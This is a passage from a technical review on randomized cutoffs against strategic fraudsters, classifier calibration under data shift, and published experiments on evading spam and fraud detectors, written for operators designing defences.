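Lisý and colleagues also solved the game using measured true and false positive rates from a network intrusion detector. They set the defender's loss from a false alarm at 15, the penalty for a caught attacker at 2 and the reward for the strongest attacks at about 10, and assumed equal numbers of strategic and non-strategic attackers. For two detectors, one of password guessing and one of Skype relay computers, committing to a random cutoff reduced the defender's loss by over 10% compared with the best fixed cutoff. On 34 other ROC curves, the reduction averaged 15% in the Stackelberg version (range 5% to 20%) and 9% in the Nash version (range 0.5% to 14%). The defender does worse in the Nash version mainly because the attacker randomizes too.

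In these games, a fixed cutoff chosen with strategic attackers in mind did only slightly better than one that ignored them, so the saving came from randomizing. Randomizing led attackers to use less than half the strength they would have used against a fixed cutoff.

The detection curves are real, but the researchers chose the costs and computed the attackers' responses. The false alarms also make the result hard to apply to payments. The Stackelberg solutions chose a cutoff with a false positive rate just below 80% in 13.5% of cases. Used that often, this cutoff alone would flag about 11% of all honest events. In the example of a million payments, it would flag some 107,000 honest payments, more than twice as many as were in the review band.

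The study also shows that an operator facing strategic attackers can't treat random switching between two cutoffs as a single cutoff in between. This works in ordinary classification, where switching gives the average of the two cutoffs' error rates. But strategic attackers would attack right at a single middle cutoff, and when the operator switches, they attack at one of the two original cutoffs instead.

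### Which cases to catch, and how often

A game played with one number doesn't cover how to combine many features. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the defender choose any rule for sorting cases into attacks and normal use. With 20 possible kinds of case, there are over a million such rules, but the paper proves that the defender loses nothing by using only 21 of them. Each of the 21 flags every case whose value to an attacker is above some limit, which the defender draws at random.

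Randomizing the threshold works by making attackers indifferent between attacks. In this model, attackers keep the reward $R$ even if the defender catches them, but then pay a fixed cost $c_d$. Among the attacks they use and the defender sometimes catches, all must have the same expected payoff, or attackers would switch to the best one. The chance of detection therefore has to rise by $1/c_d$ for each unit of reward. If getting caught costs €1,000, the chance of detection must be 30 percentage points higher for an attack worth €500 than for one worth €200. Attackers imitate normal users, but only in the behaviour that gives them the highest payoff.

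These limits apply to the attacker's reward, whereas a routing threshold usually applies to the estimated chance of fraud. Two payments with the same fraud score but different amounts should have different chances of being checked. The model assumes that both sides know the payoffs and how normal users behave, so the only thing the attacker doesn't know is the result of the random draw. Dritsoula and colleagues say that the model doesn't fit email spam, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. It fits malicious apps better, because they can make money before an app store removes them.

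In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) allow for several types of attacker. The defender knows how common each type is, but not which one is behind a given case. For each type $i$, the defender sets a limit $G_i$ on what the attacker can expect to gain from one attempt, and flags cases just often enough to enforce these limits. The defender can learn the best limits from labelled cases without first working out how honest users behave.

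They illustrate this with a simulation based on 284,807 European card transactions, replacing the real frauds with attackers who adapt. An undetected fraud earns its amount $A$ and a detected one earns nothing, so the limit $G$ leads to a simple rule:

$$\text{chance of flagging}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{G}{A}\right).$$

When false alarms cost little, the defender flags about 90% of €700 payments, which limits the attacker's expected gain to about €70. When false alarms cost roughly twelve times as much, the defender flags about 10%, and the expected gain rises to about €630. For each payment, the defender draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags the payment if its flagging probability is at least that number. Roussillon and Loiseau describe the card example as an illustration, not a system ready for use.

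*Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates prediction from decision. Its method first estimates what attackers prefer, then chooses randomized decisions that account for the attacker's best reply and the operator's practical constraints, such as limited staff. A fraud team can therefore keep its model's scores and use a separate policy to decide which cases to check.

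*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the defender randomizes the classifier's weights and the attacker randomizes the disguises. Each knows the other's options and objectives. The researchers tested the resulting filter on spam emails and malicious PDF files, against a stronger attacker who knew the filter exactly and could make a limited number of changes. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the filter caught more disguised attacks than a standard one, but slightly fewer undisguised attacks on PDF files.

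It isn't clear that randomness makes the filter robust, because a competing method with no randomness was also robust on spam. Rota Bulò and colleagues explain that both filters spread their weight over many words, so a spammer has to change more of them. They leave open how the randomized filter's robustness relates to its use of probability distributions.

### How long a secret cutoff lasts

Instead of randomizing, an operator can keep a fixed cutoff secret. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that this protection eventually fails under broad conditions. If an operator can efficiently learn a filter from labelled cases, an attacker who sees enough of the filter's decisions can learn to copy it. The attacker's task is in one way easier, because the filter's decisions follow a rule that the model can represent exactly, while the operator's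 labels may not.

An attacker can find a single cutoff from very few decisions. Suppose the attacker can make test cases with any chosen score between 0 and 1. The first test is at 0.5. If it passes, the cutoff is higher, and the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests locate the cutoff to within a thousandth. Real fraudsters rarely see the score and have to vary things like the amount or the delivery address, which takes more tests. But they can also learn more than a yes or no from the three-band policy, because a delayed answer suggests that the payment went to a reviewer.

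A threshold therefore stays secret as long as tests are expensive or their outcomes are hard to see. Secrecy can delay attackers usefully if each test uses up a stolen card, but very little if new accounts are free.

Switching at random between two filters makes them harder for an attacker to copy, but Vorobeychik and Li show that the benefit is limited. If the filters disagree on a share $\Delta$ of cases and the operator uses the first with probability $q$, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share $\Delta\min(q,1-q)$. Suppose the filters have error rates of 3% and 2% and disagree on 4% of cases. An even mix makes the best copy wrong on 2% of cases, but it raises the operator's own error rate to 2.5%, from 2% with the better filter alone. Two accurate filters can't disagree often, so switching between them does little to prevent copying. When Vorobeychik and Li trained both filters on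 more data, the advantage faded.

They also find that an operator with two filters should usually either mix them evenly, which is best against targeted attacks, or always use the better one, which is typically best against indiscriminate attacks. The policies of Lisý and colleagues mix cutoffs unevenly, with one used 54% of the time. These results don't conflict, because the attacker chooses which filter to attack in the first case and how strong an attack to risk in the second, where each strength requires its own chance of detection.

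### Fresh draws and held draws

Most of these games give the attacker one attempt, but fraudsters can often try again. Suppose a random cutoff lets a certain fraudulent payment through 20% of the time. If the operator makes a fresh draw for each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

The limit on expected gain in the card simulation fails in the same way. A €700 fraud that passes 10% of the time has an expected gain of €70 if the fraudster tries once, but about €456 if the fraudster can try up to ten times and stops at the first success.

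The operator can instead fix the draw for each account, for example by calculating it from the account number and a secret key, so that the account always gets the same cutoff. A fraudster with one account then has a 20% chance of passing, however many times they try. Ten accounts with separate draws bring the chance back to 89%, so the operator should tie the draw to something harder to replace than a login, such as a card, a device or a bank account.

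If the operator holds the draw, a fraudster who gets a lenient cutoff can keep using it. Suppose the operator closes an account after its first blocked payment. With fresh draws, a fraudster gets an average of 0.25 payments through before the account closes. With a held draw, one account in five gets every payment through, so the average over ten attempts is 2. Fresh draws are therefore better when the first refusal ends the account, while a held draw is better when a fraudster can retry after a refusal and needs only one success.

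An operator can also draw one random cutoff for everybody and keep it for a set period, such as a week. Fraudsters then can't get a new draw by opening new accounts, but one group can find the week's cutoff and share it with others.

### Moving the cutoff on a schedule

Changing the cutoff on a schedule limits how long an attacker can use knowledge of it. Suppose a fraud group makes 100 payments a day and needs a day of tests to find a new cutoff. If the operator changes the cutoff every week, the group can exploit each one for six days, or 600 payments, but if the operator changes it every day, it will have replaced each cutoff by the time the group finds it.

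The schedule has to be unpredictable. If the cutoff is always lenient in the last week of the month, fraudsters can wait for that week. The changes also have to be large enough to affect fraudsters, because one who keeps scores well below 0.85 isn't affected by a cutoff that moves between 0.90 and 0.92. A schedule that meets both conditions amounts to a random draw held for a period, so the theory of random cutoffs applies as long as attackers can't learn the draw before it changes.

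Frequent changes make learning harder for the operator as well as the adversary. Labels arrive late, so an operator who changes the cutoff daily will have changed it many times before finding out how well any one cutoff worked. Each cutoff also applies to fewer cases, which leaves less data for estimating its error rates. The operator has to record which cutoff applied to each payment, or it won't be able to separate the results of different cutoffs when the labels arrive.

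### Randomizing only the uncertain cases

An operator can draw the cutoff at random only from the range of scores where the model is unsure, and always approve the lowest scores and block the highest. Theory gives some support for such limits. Lisý and colleagues prove that a defender should never draw a cutoff whose ordinary cost alone exceeds the total cost of the best fixed cutoff. In the equilibrium of Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender ignores the least rewarding attacks.

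In the payment example, suppose 20,500 payments score just below the review band, and 500 of them are fraud. Sending all of them to reviewers would increase the workload by 40%. Sending a random quarter would increase it by 10%, and every fraudster who aims for that range would still risk review. If reviewers catch every fraud they see, this risk deters fraudsters who would lose at least three times as much if caught as they would gain if the payment went through. The others keep trying, and three quarters of their payments still get through.

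Fraudsters can also move below the randomized range, where approval is certain again. If the range is very narrow, its lower end just becomes the new threshold. The range has to be wide enough that moving below it reduces their profit, for example through smaller payments or a more expensive disguise.

All the tests described above use computed or simulated attackers, and none is a deployment by a fraud or moderation operator. The savings in these studies are therefore predictions about attackers who calculate well. Dritsoula and colleagues write that most spam filters combine some form of threshold with a standard deterministic classifier. Some operators may use a random cutoff without saying so, since they have little reason to announce it.

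### Unequal treatment, appeals and explanations

With a random cutoff, two customers with identical payments can get different decisions. One defence is that a fixed cutoff also treats nearly identical customers differently, since a payment scored 0.899 might pass and one scored 0.901 fail, though their risks are almost the same. A random cutoff gives both payments nearly the same chance of passing. That may be fair before the draw, but it is little comfort to a customer whose payment is then refused.

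The choice between fresh and held draws also affects how refusals are distributed among honest customers. Suppose 1,000 honest customers each make ten borderline payments, and the policy refuses 20% of them, or about 2,000 payments, under either method. With fresh draws, about 893 customers have at least one refusal, and the average across all customers is two. With a draw held for each account, about 200 customers have all ten payments refused and the other 800 have none. Holding the draw prevents fraudsters from getting through by retrying, but it also blocks honest customers who retry. Sending these payments to a reviewer instead of blocking them reduces the harm, if the reviewer judges the payment and doesn't just confirm the draw.

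Appeals raise a similar problem. If staff reuse the cutoff from the original draw, people who were unlucky the first time get the same result. If staff draw a new one, everyone who appeals, including fraudsters, gets another chance at a favorable cutoff. Ignoring the draw and examining the evidence is more defensible, but it takes staff time, which the cutoffs are meant to save.

The law may also require an explanation. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders who refuse an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people contest significant decisions made entirely by software and ask for a human to intervene, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post. These rules make random cutoffs awkward to use, though they don't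 single them out. "Your score was too high" is incomplete if another applicant with the same score got a loan, and a fraudster would learn from a fuller answer that a second attempt might work. The difficulty is greatest in lending, where a refusal can have serious consequences and the applicant is entitled to the reasons, and smaller when the random draw decides only whether a person reviews a payment.

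## Experiments on model confidence under shifted data

Most experiments on shifted data involve no adversary. Researchers train a model on one set of labelled cases, adjust its scores on a held-out part of that set, and test it on sets that differ increasingly from the original. They know every test case's true label, so they can measure how far accuracy falls, how well the scores still match observed frequencies, and how many errors occur above a fixed confidence cutoff, where an operator would let software decide alone.

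Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. For a payment with a fraud score of 0.02, the model's answer is "legitimate" and its confidence is 0.98.

### Expected calibration error

The binned calibration test described earlier produces a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). If bin $s$ holds $n_s$ of the $N$ predictions, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_s-\text{average confidence}_s\bigr|.$$

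Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and two bins divide them at a confidence of 0.9. The figures are hypothetical:

| | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, above 0.9 | 800 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.02 |
| Original data, below 0.9 | 200 | 0.65 | 70% | 0.05 |
| Shifted data, above 0.9 | 700 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 |
| Shifted data, below 0.9 | 300 | 0.65 | 50% | 0.15 |

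The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026 on the original data and 0.15 on the shifted data. If an operator automates every case with a score above 0.9, the error rate rises from 7% to 20%, while the share of automated cases falls only from 80% to 70%.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If 1% of payments are fraud, a model that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to separate fraud from legitimate payments. ECE can also be low despite large errors in the scores that matter most for fraud detection. In the example of a million payments, the block band holds 0.7% of them, so even a gap of 30 percentage points in that band would add only about 0.002 to the ECE.

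### Corrections fitted on the original data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of model confidence under shifted data. They tested neural networks on images, newsgroup posts and online advertising data. In the main image tests, they applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased, whichever method produced the scores.

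One of these methods was temperature scaling, a common way to correct an overconfident model after training. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant $T$, which the developer chooses to fit held-out data. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives

$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{1/T}.$$

Setting $T=2$ reduces the odds for a payment scored 0.99 from 99 to about 10, which lowers its score to 0.91. If the model becomes more overconfident on new data and the right constant is now 3, the same payment should score 0.82. The operator's system still gives it 0.91 and blocks it at a cutoff of 0.90. Temperature scaling keeps yes-or-no scores in the same order, so, like the correction for a new base rate, it has the same effect as moving the cutoff.

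On the distorted images, temperature scaling kept ECE low for small shifts. ECE rose sharply for larger ones, but temperature scaling was still better than no correction. The advertising data resemble payments more than the images do, since each of the 37 million records has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. The model predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement. Ovadia and colleagues simulated the turnover of categories by replacing categorical values at random, raising the probability of replacement in steps. After this shift, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) than no correction.

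Ensembles performed best on most measures as the data shifted. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start training from different random values. Networks that agree on familiar cases often disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average. If five networks score a payment's fraud risk at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.55, the average is 0.82. That is below a blocking threshold of 0.90, so the payment goes to a reviewer. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks but found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help under larger shifts, so model size alone doesn't explain the gain.

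Good results on the original data did not usually predict good calibration on shifted data. An operator who compares methods only on last year's validation set can therefore choose one that fails sooner.

### Natural changes in images

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in real use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used eight tasks in which the data had changed for more ordinary reasons, such as a new scanner, a different way of staining tissue samples or a different location. They trained 420 models and compared five ways of training with ten ways of correcting the scores after training.

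Their results make temperature scaling look more useful than it did in 2019, if the developer fits it differently. When they fitted the correction, they added photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks, equal to about 10% of the calibration set. Corrections fitted this way gave the best calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks. Temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data.

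However, the added photographs sometimes made calibration substantially worse on the original data. This is probably because they push the correction towards lower confidence everywhere, which suits unfamiliar cases but makes the model too cautious on familiar ones. If an operator uses a fixed cutoff, lower confidence sends more cases to review, including some that the model would have decided correctly.

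Models that started from a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both original and shifted images. Comparing models of different sizes showed that this gain came from the earlier training rather than model size. Roschewitz and colleagues also tried two changes to training that discourage extreme probabilities. Used together, these halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on two tasks when the scores were left uncorrected, but they weren't needed if the developer corrected the scores after training.

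Ensembles again improved calibration, here with only three models each. Correcting each model before averaging worked better on shifted data than correcting the average, though it was often worse on the original data. Adding the unrelated photographs often increased the error for ensembles. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend starting from foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each one and averaging the results. For a single model, they recommend temperature scaling with the unrelated photographs. They tested only images, so a bank would have to test which unrelated data, if any, helps with payments.

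### How much a system can still automate

An operator usually has an error target and wants to know how many cases the model can handle within it. Kamath, Jia and Liang measured this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) for a model that answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. The system answers if its confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise declines, which is called selective prediction. The share of questions it answers corresponds to the share of cases in the automatic bands.

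A question-answering model was trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It was then tested on mixtures that were half SQuAD and half one of five other collections, which included questions about news stories and trivia. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, so it could meet an 80% accuracy target there without declining any. On the other collections, it answered between 18% and 48% correctly. If it answered every question in the mixtures, about 60% of its answers would be correct.

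To get back to 80% accuracy, the system had to limit itself to answering 48.2% of the questions, or 21.1% for a target of 90%. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 74.9% and 66.6%, respectively. Much of the loss therefore came from confidence scores that ranked the answers badly, in addition to the model's weaker answers.

The problem came from mixing questions from different sources. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others, so a single cutoff was too strict for SQuAD questions and too lenient for the rest. When all the questions came from one source, raw confidence worked about as well as more elaborate scores. A company that expands into a new country has the same problem if it uses one cutoff for both old and new customers.

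Kamath and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether the main model's answer is correct. Its seven features were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the main model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another collection that differed from both halves of the test. The share of questions answered at 80% accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.1%, closing about 29% of the gap to a perfect ranking. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD reached 53.7%. Adding outside questions to the main model's training data instead gave 51.8%.

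Averaging 30 runs of the model, each with random parts of the network switched off, reached 57.5% without any outside data. This result agrees with those for ensembles, but the method takes 30 times as much computation per question. Combining the averages with the calibrator gave 60.0%.

These figures depend on the operator finding the right cutoff for the new mixture, which requires labels from it. An operator who kept the old cutoff would miss the target without knowing by how much. Some of the measured errors may also not be errors. In a sample of confident answers marked wrong from one pair of collections, 62% were acceptable alternatives to the official answer or nearly the same phrase.

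### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether a cutoff with a formal guarantee still works when the data change. Their systems use a language model to choose from a list of options, such as which of 77 subjects a bank customer's message is about. They tested two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

The guarantee comes from a procedure called Learn-then-Test. The operator sets aside labelled cases and tries cutoffs in order, starting with the strictest. For each cutoff, the operator counts the errors among cases scoring above it and calculates a 90% confidence upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the cutoff passes and the operator tries a more lenient one. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last cutoff that passed.

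Stricter error limits require more labelled cases. If the answered cases contain no errors, 22 are enough to certify a 10% limit and 45 to certify a 5% limit. Certifying one of Deng's limits, 0.1% fraud among approved payments, would take 2,302 approved payments with no fraud. The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

Saeed and colleagues tested a 10% limit on nine shifted sets, with three training runs of each model, for a total of 27 tests per model. When the score was the probability of the chosen option, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 tests and the larger in 5. They also trained a separate model to predict errors, using signals such as the gap between the two likeliest options and the number of options. With that score, the counts fell to 5 and 3. The tests reuse the same questions across training runs, so these counts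 don't give reliable failure rates.

The counts are also low partly because the systems often decline to answer. A system that answers nothing can't exceed an error limit, and in simulated streams from one training run, both models answered none of the bank messages or financial tweets. On exam questions from many subjects, the smaller model answered 18% and got 27% of those wrong, while the larger answered 67% and got 16% of those wrong. Switching to a stricter cutoff after an alarm about changed data lowered the smaller model's error to 10%, but the model then answered only 9% of the questions. A version certified only on the original data stayed within a 5% limit in every test by declining every shifted question with the smaller model and almost every one with the larger.

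Labelling a batch of the new data restored some automation, but not reliably. For each new type of data, Saeed and colleagues used 300 labelled cases to update the model, 100 to check the update and 160 to certify a new cutoff. On a set of customer requests where half fit none of the listed options, the updated models answered nothing with the old cutoff. With new cutoffs, the smaller model answered 44.5% with a 4.5% error rate, and the larger answered 67% with a 3.5% error rate.

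No cutoff passed for the bank messages, so neither model answered any of them. For the financial tweets, the smaller model answered about five of 400, two of them wrongly, and the larger model answered 22 of 300, six of them wrongly. On the original tasks, the smaller model's new cutoff gave an error rate of 11.6%, above the limit. These results come from a single training run, but they show that 160 labels can be too few even for a 10% limit.

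### Base rates, labels and attackers

These experiments isolate causes, but they mostly omit changes in the base rate, late labels and people who adapt, all of which fraud and moderation teams face.

Half the tasks used by Roschewitz and colleagues change how common each class is, but always along with other changes. Saeed and colleagues isolated such a shift by changing the mix of topics in a set of news articles. Alarms based on confidence or on unfamiliar inputs detected it in at most 1% of simulated streams, because each article still looked ordinary. A test that compared the mix of predicted topics with the past mix detected the full shift in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 articles.

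That success may not carry over to rare events. The test used 50 decisions at a time, and most groups of 50 payments in the payment example would contain no blocked payment. The harm was also milder than in fraud detection. Accuracy on the news articles stayed between 87% and 91%, whereas a fall in fraud from 1% to 0.2% reduces the precision of the block band from 86% to 55%.

The researchers could get labelled batches immediately. A payment company would have to wait for chargebacks or ask investigators to label a random batch, but if 1% of payments are fraudulent, 160 random payments would contain only one or two frauds.

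Real attackers appear in Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, a study of web addresses used for phishing, the theft of personal data through deceptive messages. They took about 10,000 addresses from each of four datasets, dated between 2016 and 2024, and trained models on features such as the characters in an address and whether it redirects. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected these shares of phishing addresses:

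| Training data | Tested on the same year | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | | | 68.9% |

The model trained on 2016 data lost 30 percentage points within three years and almost nothing more in the next five, with a partial recovery in between. Assuming a constant yearly decline would therefore be a poor way to decide when to retrain. Newer training data helped, but a model from 2021 did hardly better on 2024 addresses than one from 2019. Some of the decline may reflect differences in data collection. The 78.4% figure is less certain than the others because the published results repeat it for another type of model, possibly through a copying error.

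Fernando and Komninos then reclassified addresses using both the model's confidence and each address's distance from known phishing and legitimate addresses. With 2016 training data, detection rose to between 74% and 75% in each later year. The method also uses a calibration set, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data.

Between the 2016 and 2019 tests, the model's true positive rate fell from 86.3% to 56.2% while its false positive rate rose from 10.8% to 21.4%. Since both rates worsened, the model must have become worse at ranking addresses by risk, and moving the cutoff could not have restored the old performance. A lower cutoff would catch more phishing but flag even more legitimate addresses, and a higher one would flag fewer legitimate addresses but miss even more phishing. The study didn't test different cutoffs, and the phishers were adapting to filters in general,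 not to this model.

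## Experiments in which an adversary tests a filter

In attack experiments, researchers act as the adversary against one filter. They decide what the attacker knows, count the attempts and measure how many bad cases get through. Some early tests used spam filters because a spammer can add words to a message with almost no effort.

### The value of feedback to a spammer

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight, which is negative if the word is typical of legitimate mail, and block a message if the sum of its words' weights exceeds a cutoff. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, while maximum entropy fits them all together. Lowd and Meek chose cutoffs that blocked 10% of legitimate mail,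 a high rate that they attribute partly to users' labelling mistakes. In a brief trial with cutoffs that blocked 5% of legitimate mail, the filters were easier to evade.

The simulated spammer added words typical of legitimate mail. The table gives the estimated number of words needed to get half the blocked spam through, and the number of test messages the spammer sent to find them:

| | Naive Bayes: words | Tests | Maximum entropy: words | Tests |
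|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search with feedback | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Thorough search with feedback | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The spammer gains most from the early tests. Against naive Bayes, the first 3,083 tests reduce the number of words needed per message by 53, and another 59,000 reduce it by only 30 more. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The spammer also learns from feedback which guesses are good. With the list that took 112 words to beat naive Bayes, the spammer would have needed 735 against the other filter.

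The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. It was also slightly harder to evade when spammers couldn't test it, but much easier when they could, because testing let them find words with extreme weights. Adding the word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail moved a typical blocked spam message 63% of the way to the cutoff, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained the filter to use smaller weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. An operator can't tell which filter is safer from accuracy on ordinary mail, because that depends on whether spammers can see the filter's decisions.

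When the attacks added up to 100 words per message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on correctly labelled examples of the disguised spam, giving these more weight than older messages. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam, disguised or not, as they had before the attack.

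The test favoured retraining because the spammer kept using the same word lists, and Lowd and Meek used test data to decide how much weight to give the new examples. In practice, operators have to collect labels and retrain before spammers find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is possible. Lowd and Meek doubted that giving random answers would help, since a spammer can repeat a test and average the results. A random cutoff has the same weakness if it is redrawn each time.

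### When disguised spam reaches the middle band

Adding words to a spam message can get it past one filter but not another. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added words to a short spam message that two filters caught easily, making thousands of versions without using feedback from the filters. One filter, CRM114, caught every version, and adding common English words made it rate the message as more likely to be spam.

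SpamBayes, the other filter tested, sorts messages into spam, unsure and legitimate, much like the three bands of a payment system. It classed 984 of 1,000 versions of a spam message with 50 common words added as unsure, and the other 16 as spam. With 100 words added, it passed 943 versions as legitimate, and with 200 it passed them all. After training on the original message, it passed 735 of the versions with 100 added words, but still passed all of those with 200.

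In a three-band system, a weak disguise like this would send cases to reviewers before any were approved automatically. A sudden group of similar cases could warn the operator, and the reviewers' decisions could supply labels for retraining. An attacker who started with 200 words would give no such warning. All the versions came from a single message, so the counts don't show how often the disguise would work on spam in general.

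### The Taobao fraud detector

Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, tested a neural network that the shopping site Taobao used to detect fake purchases, which sellers arrange to raise their products' rankings. One of its inputs is how often a buyer has recently interacted with each category of product, for example by adding an item to the shopping cart. Fraudsters can add interactions with scripts or hired workers. The researchers changed only this input, because features such as prices are harder to manipulate.

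They tested the detector on 300,000 transactions, with about one fraud for every 30 honest purchases. Their main measure was average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against the share of frauds caught as the cutoff changes. Average precision was 0.892 without an attack. The strongest attack lowered it to 0.726, 0.434 and 0.238 when they could add at most 10, 20 and 30 records to each fraud, respectively. Under a different limit on the changes, it fell to 0.205.

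These figures don't mean that only a fifth of the blocks at Taobao's own cutoff would be correct. At that cutoff, adding at most 20 records made the detector miss 54% of the sampled frauds that had recorded interactions and 85% of those that had none. Frauds with recorded interactions had 377 on average, so 20 more is an increase of about 5%.

The researchers then used adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled simulated attacks to the training data. After this training, average precision was at least 0.859 under every attack they tried, including some with 50 added records, and 0.890 on unaltered data. According to Guo and colleagues, Taobao has trained its live detector this way since its shopping festival in November 2018.

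Adversarial training lets an operator prepare before fraudsters find a way to evade the detector, whereas Lowd and Meek retrained their filters on attacks that had already happened. But it prepares the detector only for the kinds of changes the operator simulates. The attacks were also designed to lower the detector's fraud score, which a real seller wouldn't see. A seller who could learn only from refusals would probably need more attempts or do less damage.

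### Retraining on undetected fraud

Retraining can make a detector worse if the new labels are wrong. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated a bank that approves a fraudulent transfer, records it as legitimate and uses that label to train its next model. The updated model is more likely to accept similar transfers, and the attacker then takes larger amounts.

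One study used real transfers from an Italian bank, added synthetic frauds, and tested six types of detection model that the bank updated every week or every two weeks. In each simulation, the attacker stole from 30 customers over eight weeks. When the bank updated its model every two weeks, an attacker who knew nothing about the model took between €42,000 and €350,000 on average, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. The models eventually detected fraud against 54% to 91% of the victims and protected them from further theft. Knowing the model's features and update schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage. With an exact copy of the model, the attacker took between €213,000 and €1.03 million, and the models never detected a theft.

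Updating weekly usually gave about the same results as updating every two weeks, but with the neural network it nearly doubled the losses to an attacker who had an exact copy of the network. Frequent retraining helped in Lowd and Meek's experiment because the disguised spam was correctly labeled, whereas in the bank simulation every undetected fraud added a wrong label to the training data.

As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered legitimate transfers to resemble frauds and trained the models to detect them. When attackers lacked an exact copy, losses for one type of model fell from €117,000–€265,000 to at most €3,270, but losses for another rose by 32% in one case. Attackers with an exact copy still avoided detection but took 18% to 84% less. The defence also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. In the example of a million payments, the same increase would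 raise the honest payments blocked from 990 to between about 1,120 and 1,810.

In the simulation, the bank learns of a fraud only if its model flags it. Real customers also report fraud, and with delays like those Nguyen and colleagues measured, a bank that updates its model every two weeks could correct many labels before each update. The threat is greater if customers don't notice the theft or if the bank retrains before their reports arrive. A bank could wait before adding recent approvals to the training data, but its model would then be working from older patterns. The attacker also needs control of the victims' accounts and a set of real bank transfers to practise on, which Paladini and colleagues admit is difficult to get.

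### The cost of a blocked attempt

The number of attempts alone doesn't show how expensive an attack is. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a blocked attempt can lead to usage limits or the loss of an account. They write the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

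where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of attempts, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number the system blocks, $c_0$ is the small cost of any attempt and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a blocked one. In their tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, the classifier would have blocked between 50% and 84% of attempts.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) say in *Rewriting the Budget* that the social platform X suspends an account after about five to ten violations. If the limit is ten and the platform blocks half the attempts, an account lasts about 20 attempts. At that rate, the spammer would have used up about 150 accounts in the quick search against the naive Bayes filter and about 3,100 in the thorough one.

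Suspending accounts is less effective at protecting a single cutoff. If the operator blocked half the tests in the ten-test search described earlier, the attacker would have only five violations, which might be too few to lose the account.

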